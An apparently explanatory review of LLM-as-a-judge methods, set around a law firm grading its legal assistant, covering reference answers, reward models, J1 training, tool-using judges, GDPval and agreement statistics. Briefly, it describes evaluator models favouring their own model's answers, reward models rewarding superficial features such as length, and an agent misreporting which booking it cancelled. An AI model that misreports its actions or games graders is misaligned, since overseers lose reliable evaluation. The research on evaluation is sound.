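With the answer key, the evaluator does little more than compare two numbers under a stated tolerance, so the 0.98 is not evidence of scientific judgement. The other two rows are more informative. Giving the evaluator up to eight passages from the literature hardly helped, because eight excerpts are too few to check a median over hundreds of papers. The score in the second row is almost exactly right only because wrong rejections and wrong acceptances nearly cancelled out.

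That balance depends on which system is under test. One of the six could query the device records with SQL, a database language, and its mistakes were harder to spot. Without the key, Opus accepted 46.6% of this system's wrong answers and put its score at 66.4% instead of 52.6%. Showing Opus the queries and their results exposed some of the mistakes it had missed, such as a query that calculated a mean instead of a median, but it still accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.8% when it had the key.

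The smaller Qwen3-14B did far worse. Without the key, it gave the top rank to a system that answered from memory and was right only 4.2% of the time.

A reference answer isn't always the best thing to give an evaluator model. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what evaluator models received while keeping the models and the rest of the instructions the same. In one test, three models judged 1,100 claims with and without the documents the claims should be based on. The models were scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims a model flags and the share of sound claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The three models scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but it scored much lower without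 the documents than the cheapest did with them.

In one of their examples, an assistant retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house and replied that it could not estimate the cost from them. An evaluator model given only this reply found nothing wrong with it. When the evaluator was also given the passages, it pointed out that the first one included a price per square foot.

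Kumar and colleagues then compared sources with reference answers on two kinds of task, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the evaluator:

| What the evaluator model received | News summaries | Questions with one correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference answer only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | about 0.90 |

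For summaries, adding a good reference summary removed most of the benefit of giving the evaluator the source article. A news article has many acceptable summaries, and the evaluator often flagged correct sentences, probably because the reference had left those facts out. The reference helped where only one answer was correct, although part of that gain is automatic because a correct answer repeats the reference. The result for summaries comes from one dataset and one evaluator model, but two repeat runs gave nearly the same figures.

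Some legal questions, such as when a filing is due, have one correct answer, and the firm should supply it. A question on which courts disagree may have several defensible answers, and a single model answer could lead the evaluator to reject the others. In that case the firm would do better to supply the legal authorities and say in the rubric that any defensible position is acceptable.

An evaluator may not need the full source text. When Kumar and colleagues gave theirs only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source, though with more false alarms. For a legal answer, however, the decisive text may be in a later case that the assistant never cited, so any selection from the cited cases would miss it.

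Poor grading does more damage if a model acts on it. In another experiment, an evaluator gave models feedback on their answers without seeing the instructions those answers had to follow. After one revision, the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the models to revise, with no feedback, raised it to 87%.

### Training on graded examples

Training can make a small model a better grader, and the oldest method is imitation. In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) collected 105,000 tasks, with answers from 11 open models. GPT-4 compared two answers to each task, scored both and explained its reasons. Zhu and colleagues used 100,000 of these examples to train models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In this supervised training, the model predicts each word of GPT-4's judgement from the words before it, and the training adjusts the parameters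 to make the actual next word more probable.

An evaluator model learns habits as well as standards from its example judgements, so Zhu and colleagues altered the examples in three ways. They swapped the two answers and their scores, so that an answer's position wouldn't predict whether it won. They also added examples with reference answers and then randomly removed some of the references, because a model trained only without references graded poorly when given one, and vice versa.

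The trained models agreed with GPT-4 over 90% of the time. This shows that they learned to imitate GPT-4, but it is much weaker evidence that GPT-4 was right. The models gave their scores before their reasons, which saves time if nobody needs the reasons but means the reasoning cannot improve the score.

### Reward models

A reward model doesn't write anything. It reads a question and an answer and produces one number, its reward, which is higher for better answers. People find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to give each a consistent number, so developers usually train reward models on such choices. They connect choices to numbers with a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

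probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers. If people preferred A, the Bradley-Terry loss for that pair is

loss = −log(probability that A beats B).

Suppose a lawyer preferred answer A, and the model gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. The formula gives A a 73% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.31. If the rewards were swapped, A's chance would be 27% and the loss 1.31. Training changes the parameters to reduce the total loss over many thousands of pairs. For each pair, it works to raise r_A and lower r_B in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong result, so the model learns most from the pairs it got badly wrong.

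The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Adding 5 to both would change neither the probability nor the loss, so training doesn't give a single reward a meaning on its own. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* describes such scores as "only meaningful within one prompt". If the commuting answer gets a reward of 3 and an answer about dismissal gets 2, the first isn't necessarily more acceptable. The firm would have to calibrate the rewards against lawyers' verdicts before it could choose one pass mark for all its questions.

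Reward models can also learn to reward superficial features, such as length, that happened to correlate with the preferred answers. Krumdick and colleagues tested five reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench. On the expert-graded questions, some were no better at picking the correct answer than simple measures of overlap in wording with an expert's answer.

### Learning to reason before the verdict

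Newer training methods try to improve the reasoning that leads to the verdict. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a teacher model writes several judgements of the same pair of answers, some reaching the right verdict and some the wrong one. Training then makes the evaluator more likely to produce the right judgements relative to the wrong ones. In reinforcement learning, the evaluator writes its own judgements, so no teacher's are needed, and training rewards those that end in the right verdict.

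In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train evaluator models at Meta. They needed pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, and made 22,000 without human graders. About 5,000 were for maths problems, where the worse answer had the wrong result. The other 17,000 began with real requests to chatbots. A model slightly altered each request and answered the altered version, which produced a fluent but worse answer to the original. In the firm's question, for example, the model might replace the Sixth Circuit with the Ninth.

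The basic reward was 1 for choosing the better answer and 0 otherwise. To discourage the model from favouring a position, Whitehouse and colleagues also used a reward that it earned only by choosing correctly in both orders. The training method, called GRPO, has the model write a group of judgements for the same input and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

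If two of eight judgements are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right judgement has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes every step of a judgement, including the reasoning, more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If all eight judgements are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that input.

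Whitehouse and colleagues started from Llama-3.3-70B. They compared the result, J1, with the original model, with a version called EvalPlanner that used the same data but DPO, and with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model with no special training in grading:

| Share of correct choices | Llama-3.3-70B | EvalPlanner (DPO) | J1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, right in both orders | 48.6% | 56.6% | 60.0% | 68.9% |
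| PPE Correctness | 65.7% | 70.2% | 72.9% | 76.5% |
| PPE Preference | 65.9% | 65.6% | 66.3% | 68.0% |

J1 gained 11.4 and 7.2 points on the first two tests, which are mostly about which answer is correct. Most of this gain also appeared with DPO, so the training data probably mattered more than reinforcement learning. The third test uses real people's preferences between chatbot answers, and J1 gained only 0.4 points on it, which could easily be chance. Even DeepSeek-R1 scored just 68.0% on that test, so the preferences may be too inconsistent for any model to predict much better. DeepSeek-R1 also beat J1 on all three tests, so a firm that can afford a strong general model might not gain from training a smaller one.

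J1 learned to list criteria, write its own reference answer, compare the two answers with that reference and recheck their correctness. A model that can't answer the question will write a bad reference, so this method has the weakness that Krumdick and colleagues found.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version that grades one answer at a time, from 0 to 10. It was trained on the same pairs and rewarded when it gave the better answer the higher grade. Because it grades each answer separately, it can't favour one for its position. But its training rewards only the order of the grades, so a 7, like a Bradley-Terry reward, has no fixed meaning.

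In programming, correct verdicts can also come from running tests. *JURIST* (2026) trains an evaluator model to choose between candidate programs, and tests the programs to check whether the model chose well. Legal questions have no such tests, so a law firm that wanted to train an evaluator on its own questions would need its lawyers to supply the verdicts.

### How long training lasts

A trained evaluator model learns from the answers of existing AI models, but its users will want to grade answers from newer ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how much this matters. They collected answers to difficult maths problems from two groups of open models, one older and weaker, the other newer and stronger. Each test pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model. They trained three base models on each group's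 answers by three methods (supervised training, DPO and both together), which gave nine evaluator models per group.

All nine evaluator models trained on the older answers were less accurate on the newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining on newer answers raised every model's accuracy on those answers, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The gain was at most 2.0 points with supervised training alone and at least 4.0 with methods that included DPO.

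Familiarity with the kind of answer being graded seems to matter, because eight of the nine retrained evaluators were more accurate on the newer answers than on the older ones. A strong model's mistakes are often subtle, which might make the newer answers harder to grade, but if that were the whole explanation, the retrained evaluators should also have been less accurate on them. Retraining did little harm to accuracy on the older answers, which changed by between −3.3 and +2.1 points.

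It may not be necessary to train an evaluator from scratch each time. Singh and colleagues took the three DPO evaluators trained on older answers and continued training them on newer ones. Two came within a point of an evaluator trained from scratch on the newer answers, and the third fell 3.3 points short.

Unfamiliar questions were a bigger problem than unfamiliar answers. The researchers compared the evaluators' accuracy on new answers to training questions with their accuracy on questions they had never seen. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points, and 0.6 points higher in the other. The largest of the three base models usually lost the most accuracy. Perhaps the evaluators had partly learned the answers to the training questions, which would help them grade any answer to those questions but not answers to other questions.

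Clients will keep asking the firm new questions, so the firm should test a trained evaluator on questions left out of its training, and test it again when the firm changes its assistant. These effects may differ in size in law, though the researchers found broadly similar patterns on a second set of questions covering 14 subjects, including law.

### Evaluators that look things up

All the evaluator models described so far judge from a fixed text. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews evaluators that carry out their own checks before deciding. Under the survey's definition, the evaluator must obtain evidence, verify something specific or reconsider a judgement in the light of another check, and then use the result. Extra runs and votes alone do not meet this definition.

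Such an evaluator can check things outside the text. An AI agent may report that it has cancelled a customer's booking when it has cancelled someone else's, and the conversation would look the same if it had cancelled the right one. An evaluator that can query the booking database will find the mistake. It can also run a program to see whether it works, open the files an agent reported changing, or try the buttons on a website. It can look up facts that are missing from both the prompt and the model's memory, such as the current recommended dose of a drug.

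Running code and searching were the most common tools among 34 tool-using evaluators that You and colleagues surveyed. Some systems follow a fixed sequence of checks, while others choose the next step based on what they have found. *OpenReward* (2025), for example, trains a reward model to use tools when it grades long answers, and the survey describes the model as searching when the evidence it has is too weak.

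Developers can also train an evaluator to decide when to use a tool. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that gives full reward only if the verdict is right, the output has the required format and the model follows the rules for tool use. On questions about safety or general helpfulness, the model earns the format reward only if it uses no tools, which discourages unnecessary tool calls.

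For the commuting answer, an evaluator with access to a legal database could confirm that each cited case exists, find the passage that is supposed to support each statement, and check whether later decisions overruled the case. An evaluator that reads only the answer can't make these checks, however well trained it is. The checks take more time and money than a single reading, and they work only if the search finds the right material. When Kumar and colleagues gave an evaluator the wrong source document, its false alarms on error-free answers rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per answer, so a careless search could be worse than no search.

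Evidence on whether tools improve verdicts overall is still mixed. You et al. compared five tool-using or multi-agent evaluators on three shared benchmarks and found uneven gains. But those benchmarks mostly involve choosing the better of two texts, and an evaluator gains little from opening files or querying a database if the text already contains everything it needs. A fairer test would use answers whose faults can be found only by checking information outside the text.

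## How closely do evaluator models match expert judgement?

On some tasks, evaluator models agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other, especially when the model has a reference answer to grade against. On other tasks, they agree with experts much less often than that. The same model can also look excellent on one measure of agreement and mediocre on another.

### GDPval

GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations and are based on work they had done. A task takes an expert seven hours on average, and the product may be a document, spreadsheet, slide deck or design file.

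For 220 of the tasks, people from the relevant occupation compared AI models' work with a human professional's. They saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which they ranked. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model made three attempts at each task, and three people graded each attempt. The blinding was imperfect, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes named itself. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human's work in 47.6% of comparisons.

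Grading like this is slow and expensive, so OpenAI also trained an evaluator model, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. A verdict counts as 1 if the grader prefers the AI model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders,

agreement = average of (1 − |first score − second score|).

A pair of graders gets full credit for choosing the same winner, half credit if one calls a tie and the other picks a winner, and no credit for choosing opposite winners. By this measure, agreement was 70.8% between two experts and 65.7% between the evaluator and an expert.

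The experts' 70.8% agreement and the evaluator's 65.7% need to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. Two graders who picked winners by tossing a coin would score 50%. An evaluator that called every comparison a tie would also score 50%, or more if the experts sometimes called ties too. If chance agreement is 50%, correcting for it turns the experts' figure into about 0.42 and the evaluator's into about 0.31. Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa and Krippendorff's alpha less suitable here because the scores are ordered, although alpha has a version for ordered grades.

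The averages also hide differences between the models under test. Agreement was highest on the weakest models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's and seldom wins. The evaluator matched the experts less well on capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models often favour their own answers. Close contests are harder to grade, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, because the evaluator came nearest to the experts' level of agreement with each other on other companies' models, which included the strongest one. This weakness matters because a developer would most want to use such an evaluator on its own latest models.

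The 65.7% figure also leaves out 12 of the 220 tasks, which the evaluator often could not grade or was likely to grade badly. Some required internet access, and others required running code in languages other than Python. OpenAI still recommends human experts for grading GDPval.

### Is agreement between experts a ceiling?

Algebra shows that a grader can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. The 71% agreement between experts is therefore not the most any grader could achieve, although such figures are often read that way. The evaluator is more than five points below the maximum.

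Suppose that each comparison has one right verdict and one wrong one, that every expert is right with probability p, and that the experts' mistakes are independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71,

which gives p = 0.82. A perfect grader agrees with an expert whenever the expert is right, which is 82% of the time. The ceiling is therefore 82%. If the evaluator is right with probability q, then

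qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = 0.66,

and q is about 0.75. The gap of five points in agreement corresponds to seven or eight points in accuracy, because the expert's own mistakes blur the difference between a better grader and a worse one.

The ceiling also depends on whom the evaluator is compared with. Under the same assumptions, a majority of three experts is right 92% of the time, and the evaluator would agree with it 71% of the time. The fair comparison is with a fourth expert, who would agree with the majority 77% of the time. Comparing the evaluator's figure with the 71% agreement between two experts would make the evaluator look as good as an expert.

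The weakest assumption is that experts make their mistakes independently. Suppose that on 10% of comparisons every expert makes the same mistake, perhaps by preferring a well-formatted report with a wrong total. If two experts still agree on 71% of all comparisons, each is right only 72% of the time, so a perfect grader would agree with each of them 72% of the time. An evaluator that shared this one mistake but was otherwise perfect would agree with them 82% of the time, so ranking evaluators by agreement would put it well above the perfect grader.

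Ties make the calculation even rougher. The 29-point shortfall from full agreement could mean that two experts choose opposite winners in 29% of comparisons, or that they never choose opposite winners but in 58% of comparisons one sees a tie where the other has a preference. The 82% and 75% are therefore estimates for a simplified version of GDPval. Whether or not they are accurate, an evaluator can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other, and some evaluators do in several of the studies below.

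### Twenty-one models on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues compared 21 evaluator models from nine providers, including several released in early 2026, and collected about 541,000 judgements. They used three sets of paired answers. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons with experts' preferences, JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs with an official winner. The table shows six of the models, with raw agreement, kappa and rank by kappa:

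| Evaluator model | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85%, 0.51 (1st) | 96%, 0.84 (2nd) | 96%, 0.90 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85%, 0.49 (2nd) | 96%, 0.88 (1st) | 94%, 0.88 (4th) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85%, 0.49 (3rd) | 79%, 0.55 (13th) | 92%, 0.83 (12th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84%, 0.47 (5th) | 66%, 0.28 (20th) | 89%, 0.77 (17th) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83%, 0.44 (15th) | 83%, 0.65 (7th) | 94%, 0.87 (6th) |
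| Minimax M2.7 | 83%, 0.43 (17th) | 87%, 0.72 (5th) | 92%, 0.83 (10th) |

On MT-Bench, kappa was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for every model. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because MT-Bench has three verdicts (A, B or a tie). At that rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.78, but they report about 0.48. Even a chance rate of 50%, the rate for two equally common verdicts, would give 0.70.

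Most of the remaining gap comes from ties, which kappa includes and the raw figure leaves out. If the humans call 20% of comparisons ties, the model calls none, and they agree on 85% of the rest, they agree on 68% of the whole set. Chance agreement is then 40%, and kappa is 0.47, almost exactly the reported value. Ties seem to account for about three-fifths of the gap, or more if chance agreement is below 50%. Failing to call ties is a milder fault than choosing the worse answer.

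In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025), three experts agreed with each other 66% of the time on a set of 120 MT-Bench comparisons, with a kappa of 0.49, when ties count as a verdict. The best evaluator models, with a kappa of 0.48, therefore match an expert on MT-Bench about as well as another expert does, though the two kappas come from studies that used different selections of comparisons.

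The rankings changed a good deal between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places from MT-Bench to JudgeBench, and Minimax M2.7 rose 12. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on every benchmark. Some of this movement means little, because all 21 kappas on MT-Bench lie between 0.38 and 0.51. Sampling error alone is about ±0.03, as large as the gap between fifth and fifteenth place.

Llama's kappa of 0.28 on JudgeBench is too low to be due to sampling error. It is probably low because JudgeBench requires an evaluator to work out which answer is correct, while MT-Bench only requires it to share people's tastes. To keep the comparison even, Norman and colleagues also switched off or restricted some models' built-in reasoning, which may have lowered those models' results on JudgeBench in particular. The law firm could not use either ranking to choose an evaluator for its 1,000 answers. It would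 need to test the candidates on legal answers that its lawyers had graded.

### A jury of models and a second panel of physicians

Few studies ask a second group of experts to do exactly the evaluator's job. *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) did so with the records of 300 patients from South African public hospitals. For each patient, two internal medicine physicians or two paediatricians studied the file separately, then met and agreed on a diagnosis. They scored other diagnoses of the same patients against their own, 300 from AI models and 30 from the doctors on the ward. They gave scores from 1 to 5 each for the diagnosis, the list of alternatives considered at admission, the patient's safety and, for the AI diagnoses only, the clinical reasoning.

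The jury consisted of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. Each model received the physicians' diagnosis and reasoning as the correct answer and gave the same kinds of score. Rouillard and colleagues then averaged the models' scores. Other pairs of physicians rescored 30 of the AI diagnoses using the same information as the jury, without the full patient file.

The jury was much stricter than the first panels, scoring 0.9 to 1.3 points lower on average and rarely giving a 5. But it put the diagnoses in a similar order. Its rank correlation with the first panels was 0.68 for the diagnosis score and 0.52 for safety, compared with 0.40 and 0.29 for the second panels. The second panels' correlations are imprecise because they come from only 30 cases, and the 95% interval around the 0.40 runs from 0.07 to 0.67. Rouillard and colleagues also compared the jury with the second panels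 on the same 30 cases, resampling those cases many times. The jury had the higher rank correlation in 76% to nearly 100% of the samples, depending on the score.

Rouillard and colleagues paid special attention to dangerous mistakes. They counted a severe error when the first panel scored a diagnosis only 1 or 2 for safety and another grader scored it at least three points higher. The jury made this error on 4.2% of the dangerous diagnoses and the second panels on 16.7%. The researchers estimated a 96.3% probability that the jury's true rate is lower than the second panels'.

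These percentages correspond to very few cases. They are consistent with about 4 errors in 95 diagnoses for the jury and 2 in 12 for the second panels, which would give 95% intervals of roughly 1% to 10% for the jury and 2% to 48% for the second panels. If the second panels had made one fewer error, the probability in the jury's favour would drop to about 85%.

The jury's strictness also helps it on this measure. A grader that gave every diagnosis a 1 for safety would never make a severe error, but it would be useless. Rouillard and colleagues later raised the jury's scores to the physicians' level with isotonic regression, a correction fitted to the human scores. The severe-error rates come from the uncorrected scores, and a jury that scored higher might well miss dangerous diagnoses more often.

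Combining three models gave little protection against severe errors. Of the eight severe errors made by at least one model, five were made by at least two. Some of the errors were arguably not the models' fault. In one case, the physicians marked a diagnosis as dangerous for omitting tuberculosis, although the diagnosis included it. In another, the physicians knew that a stroke patient was young, which affects treatment, but the models had not received the patient's age.

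Two physicians still had to study every patient's file and make a diagnosis. The jury then had the easier job of comparing new diagnoses with theirs, which spared physicians the repeated scoring. This let the jury score 3,034 diagnoses for the main study, about ten times as many as the first panels had scored. The law firm could divide the work in the same way, with lawyers preparing a model answer to each question and evaluator models comparing every new assistant's answers with it.

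### Correlation and agreement

Correlation measures whether two graders put answers in the same order and space them similarly, while agreement measures whether they give the same grades. Nagl notes that a grader can have a perfect correlation with a lawyer and still be too generous every time. A grader can also give mostly the same grades as a lawyer and have a low correlation. Suppose a lawyer grades five answers 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and an evaluator gives 5, 6, 7, 8 and 5. The evaluator matches the lawyer on four of the five answers, but its one large mistake brings the correlation down to 0.24.

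The South African jury provides a real example. For the diagnosis score, ranking the graders by correlation gives exactly the opposite order from ranking them by kappa (here a version that counts near misses as partial agreement):

| Grader | Rank correlation with first panels | Weighted kappa with first panels |
|---|---|---|
| Jury (average of three) | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
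| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| o3 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

The differences in correlation between the single models are too small to be meaningful. The jury may rank answers better than o3 because averaging three models' scores removes some of their noise. The averaged scores are still too strict, however, and o3, the least strict model, comes closest to the physicians' actual scores. The firm would therefore do better with a grader like the jury for comparing two assistants, but with one like o3, or a corrected jury, for applying its lawyers' pass mark.

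*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 evaluator models using both correlation and kappa. The models and three trained experts compared 1,994 answers with reference answers and scored each as wrong, partly right or right. Thirty-six models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score. Nine of these 36 failed the next test because their kappa was too far below the experts' own, which averaged 0.80. These nine could tell good answers from bad ones, but their scores did not match the experts' closely enough.

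The same five models, however, ranked highest on both measures. Their average kappas with the experts ran from 0.804 to 0.813, slightly above the 0.801 between the experts themselves. The excess is small, and the task was fairly easy because every grader had the reference answer, but it illustrates that agreement between experts does not mathematically cap a model's agreement with them. Han and colleagues also sort the successful models into "human-like" and "super-consistent". That division is fragile because it depends on the spread of three kappas, one for each pair of experts. A model with a kappa of 0.804 was classed as super-consistent, but one with 0.806 was not.

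Studies often report a mix of measures, which makes their results hard to compare. *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models write appeal court judgments, had four legal experts check an evaluator model on 50 cases. Kappa was 0.45 for the categorical verdict, and the rank correlations for four qualities of the judgments ranged from 0.45 for factual consistency to 0.77 for consistency of the verdict. *AppellateGen* describes the kappa as substantial, but on the usual scale 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate.

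### The Alternative Annotator Test

None of these measures comes with a threshold for acceptable agreement. Calderon and colleagues propose a yes-or-no test of whether a model matches a panel about as well as the panel's own members do. The test requires at least three people who have graded the same answers, and usually 50 to 100 answers.

Suppose lawyers A, B and C have each graded the same 100 answers. The firm first sets A aside and treats B and C as the standard. For each answer, it counts how many of B and C agreed with the model and how many agreed with A. The one with more matches wins that answer. Say the model and A tie on 80 answers, A wins 12 and the model wins 8. The model does at least as well as A on 88% of the answers, and A does at least as well as the model on 92%.

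The firm then gives the model an allowance, because it costs far less than a lawyer. Calderon and colleagues set this at 20 percentage points when the humans are experts, 15 for other skilled graders and 10 for crowd workers. Subtracting 20 points lowers A's figure to 72%, and a t-test checks whether the model's 88% is higher by more than luck would explain. The difference is 16 points with a standard error of about 4.5, so the model beats A. The firm repeats this with B and then C set aside, and corrects for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the lawyers, which means two in a panel of three.

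In this example the model did slightly worse than A, and it beat A only because of the 20-point allowance. The firm can reasonably accept a slightly worse grader that costs almost nothing, but it should decide how much worse before it sees the results.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With the right prompt, at least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench. Results also varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour features, such as the number of colours, but they did poorly on shape features, such as an irregular border. A firm that uses a rubric would therefore benefit from running the test on each criterion separately.

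A model can pass the test without being right. Calderon and colleagues prove that for tasks with fixed categories, the ideal evaluator under their test is one that always gives the panel's majority verdict. If all three lawyers on a panel overlook that a later court overruled a case, an evaluator that catches the error scores lower than one that also misses it. The test can justify replacing one of these lawyers with the model, but it can't show that either grades well.

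It also requires the same people to grade every item, which is rare in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a sample of items with three human verdicts each, replaces one of the three with the model's, and checks how far Krippendorff's alpha falls. By default it allows disagreement, which is one minus alpha, to grow by a tenth. If the humans' alpha is 0.60, the mixed panel's disagreement may rise from 0.40 to 0.44, so its alpha may fall to 0.56.

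Across 20 datasets, 18 newer models passed in 71 of 201 combinations when prompted to reason step by step. They passed in 95 when each could use its best prompt, though some of the extra passes may be luck, because trying several prompts gives a model more chances to pass. In 49 of the 71 passes, agreement rose when the model replaced a person, which would be unlikely if human agreement were an upper limit.

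One dataset, made up of small photographs with known labels, allowed a check against correct answers. People were right about 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works where people are mostly right. Passing means much less when people barely agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass once the humans' alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2.

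### When more than one verdict is defensible

These comparisons all treat a mismatch between the model and an expert as an error by one of them. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, by Luke Guerdan and colleagues, examines rating tasks in which several verdicts may be correct, a condition they call indeterminacy. Most evaluations use forced choice, so a grader who finds both "acceptable" and "not acceptable" reasonable still has to pick one. People and models may then pick different verdicts even when they consider the same verdicts reasonable.

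This can make the worse evaluator look better. Suppose 800 of the firm's 1,000 answers have one clear verdict, and either verdict is defensible on the other 200. The lawyers reject these doubtful answers. Evaluator X judges all 800 clear answers correctly and identifies the other 200 as doubtful, but it accepts them, so it agrees with the lawyers 80% of the time. Evaluator Y gets 100 of the clear answers wrong but rejects the 200 doubtful ones, so it agrees 90% of the time. The firm would choose Y, although X made no mistakes.

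Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking for a response set, in which the grader marks every verdict that seems reasonable. The lawyers and X would each mark both verdicts on the 200 doubtful answers, and X's agreement would rise to 100%. A third option such as "could be either" has the same effect if graders always use it when both verdicts are reasonable.

Guerdan and colleagues also model how raters make forced choices. Each rater starts with the set of verdicts they would endorse after careful thought. Slips of attention change some of these sets, and each rater then picks one verdict from the resulting set. Suppose that 60% of lawyers would endorse only "acceptable" for a certain answer, 10% only "not acceptable" and 30% both, and that nobody slips. If a third of the lawyers who would endorse both pick "acceptable", the vote is 70% in favour. If two thirds do, it is 80%, although nobody's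 opinion of the answer has changed. Nobody can tell from the votes alone which of these happened. To keep the mathematics manageable, they assume that all raters slip and choose in the same way for a given item, which is probably not quite true of lawyers with different temperaments.

To see how much this matters in practice, they used five commercial models to rate whether texts were toxic. They assessed how useful each model was for deciding which texts to block and for estimating what share of the texts is toxic. The evaluator selected by standard validation performed up to 34% worse than the one selected by their own approach. That figure is a maximum from a single task on which people are known to disagree, so it should not be assumed to hold for legal answers.

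The remedy, letting the firm's lawyers mark both verdicts, adds little to the time they spend reading an answer. The firm would then have to decide whether a doubtful answer counts as acceptable. Under forced choice, each lawyer and each evaluator model already makes that decision separately, without recording it.

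## How can an evaluator model's errors be measured and corrected?

The firm can measure how often its evaluator model is wrong by having lawyers grade a sample of the answers it graded. The firm can use this calibration set to estimate the model's sensitivity and specificity, then correct the score that the model gives the assistant on the other answers. Any mistakes in the lawyers' verdicts carry over into the corrected score.

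Calibration has two meanings. A model's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A model's scores are calibrated if they match the human scale on average, so that answers it scores at 7 also average 7 from human graders. A model can be calibrated in one sense but not the other; for example, it might score every answer two points too low but accurately report how likely each one is to be acceptable.

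### Confidence that matches accuracy

Accurate confidence scores would help the firm decide which verdicts a lawyer should check. Researchers usually measure their accuracy with expected calibration error. They group the verdicts by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were right, and average the gaps. If a model gives 100 verdicts with 90% confidence and 75 are right, the gap for that group is 15 percentage points.

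Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked ten models whether 2,700 texts were faithful to their sources, and how confident they were on a scale from 0 to 100. Hsiao then added two things to the instructions. One was a warning that the model had been consistently overconfident in the past, and the other was a request to argue both sides before deciding. The table shows the calibration error for five of the models:

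| Evaluator model | Basic instructions | With warning and debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 11.2% |

Newer models were not better calibrated than older ones. Most of the improvement came from the warning, which cut the error by an average of 3.6 points on the five newer models, while the debate alone hardly changed it. The full instructions made the older models slightly less accurate and the newer ones slightly more accurate.

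A program can also read the probability that the model assigned to its verdict, but fewer companies now provide this. According to Hsiao, Anthropic has never offered it for Claude, Google withdrew it with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI offers it only in some configurations of its newer models. Even when the probability is available, it may be of little use. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found that these probabilities bunch above 0.999 when a model writes its verdict in a structured format. On three Qwen3.5 models, they tended to be higher for wrong verdicts than for right ones. Qi and colleagues got a better signal from the model's written reasoning, for instance by checking whether its steps supported its verdict. On the same Qwen models, this signal ranked a right verdict above a wrong one 56% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

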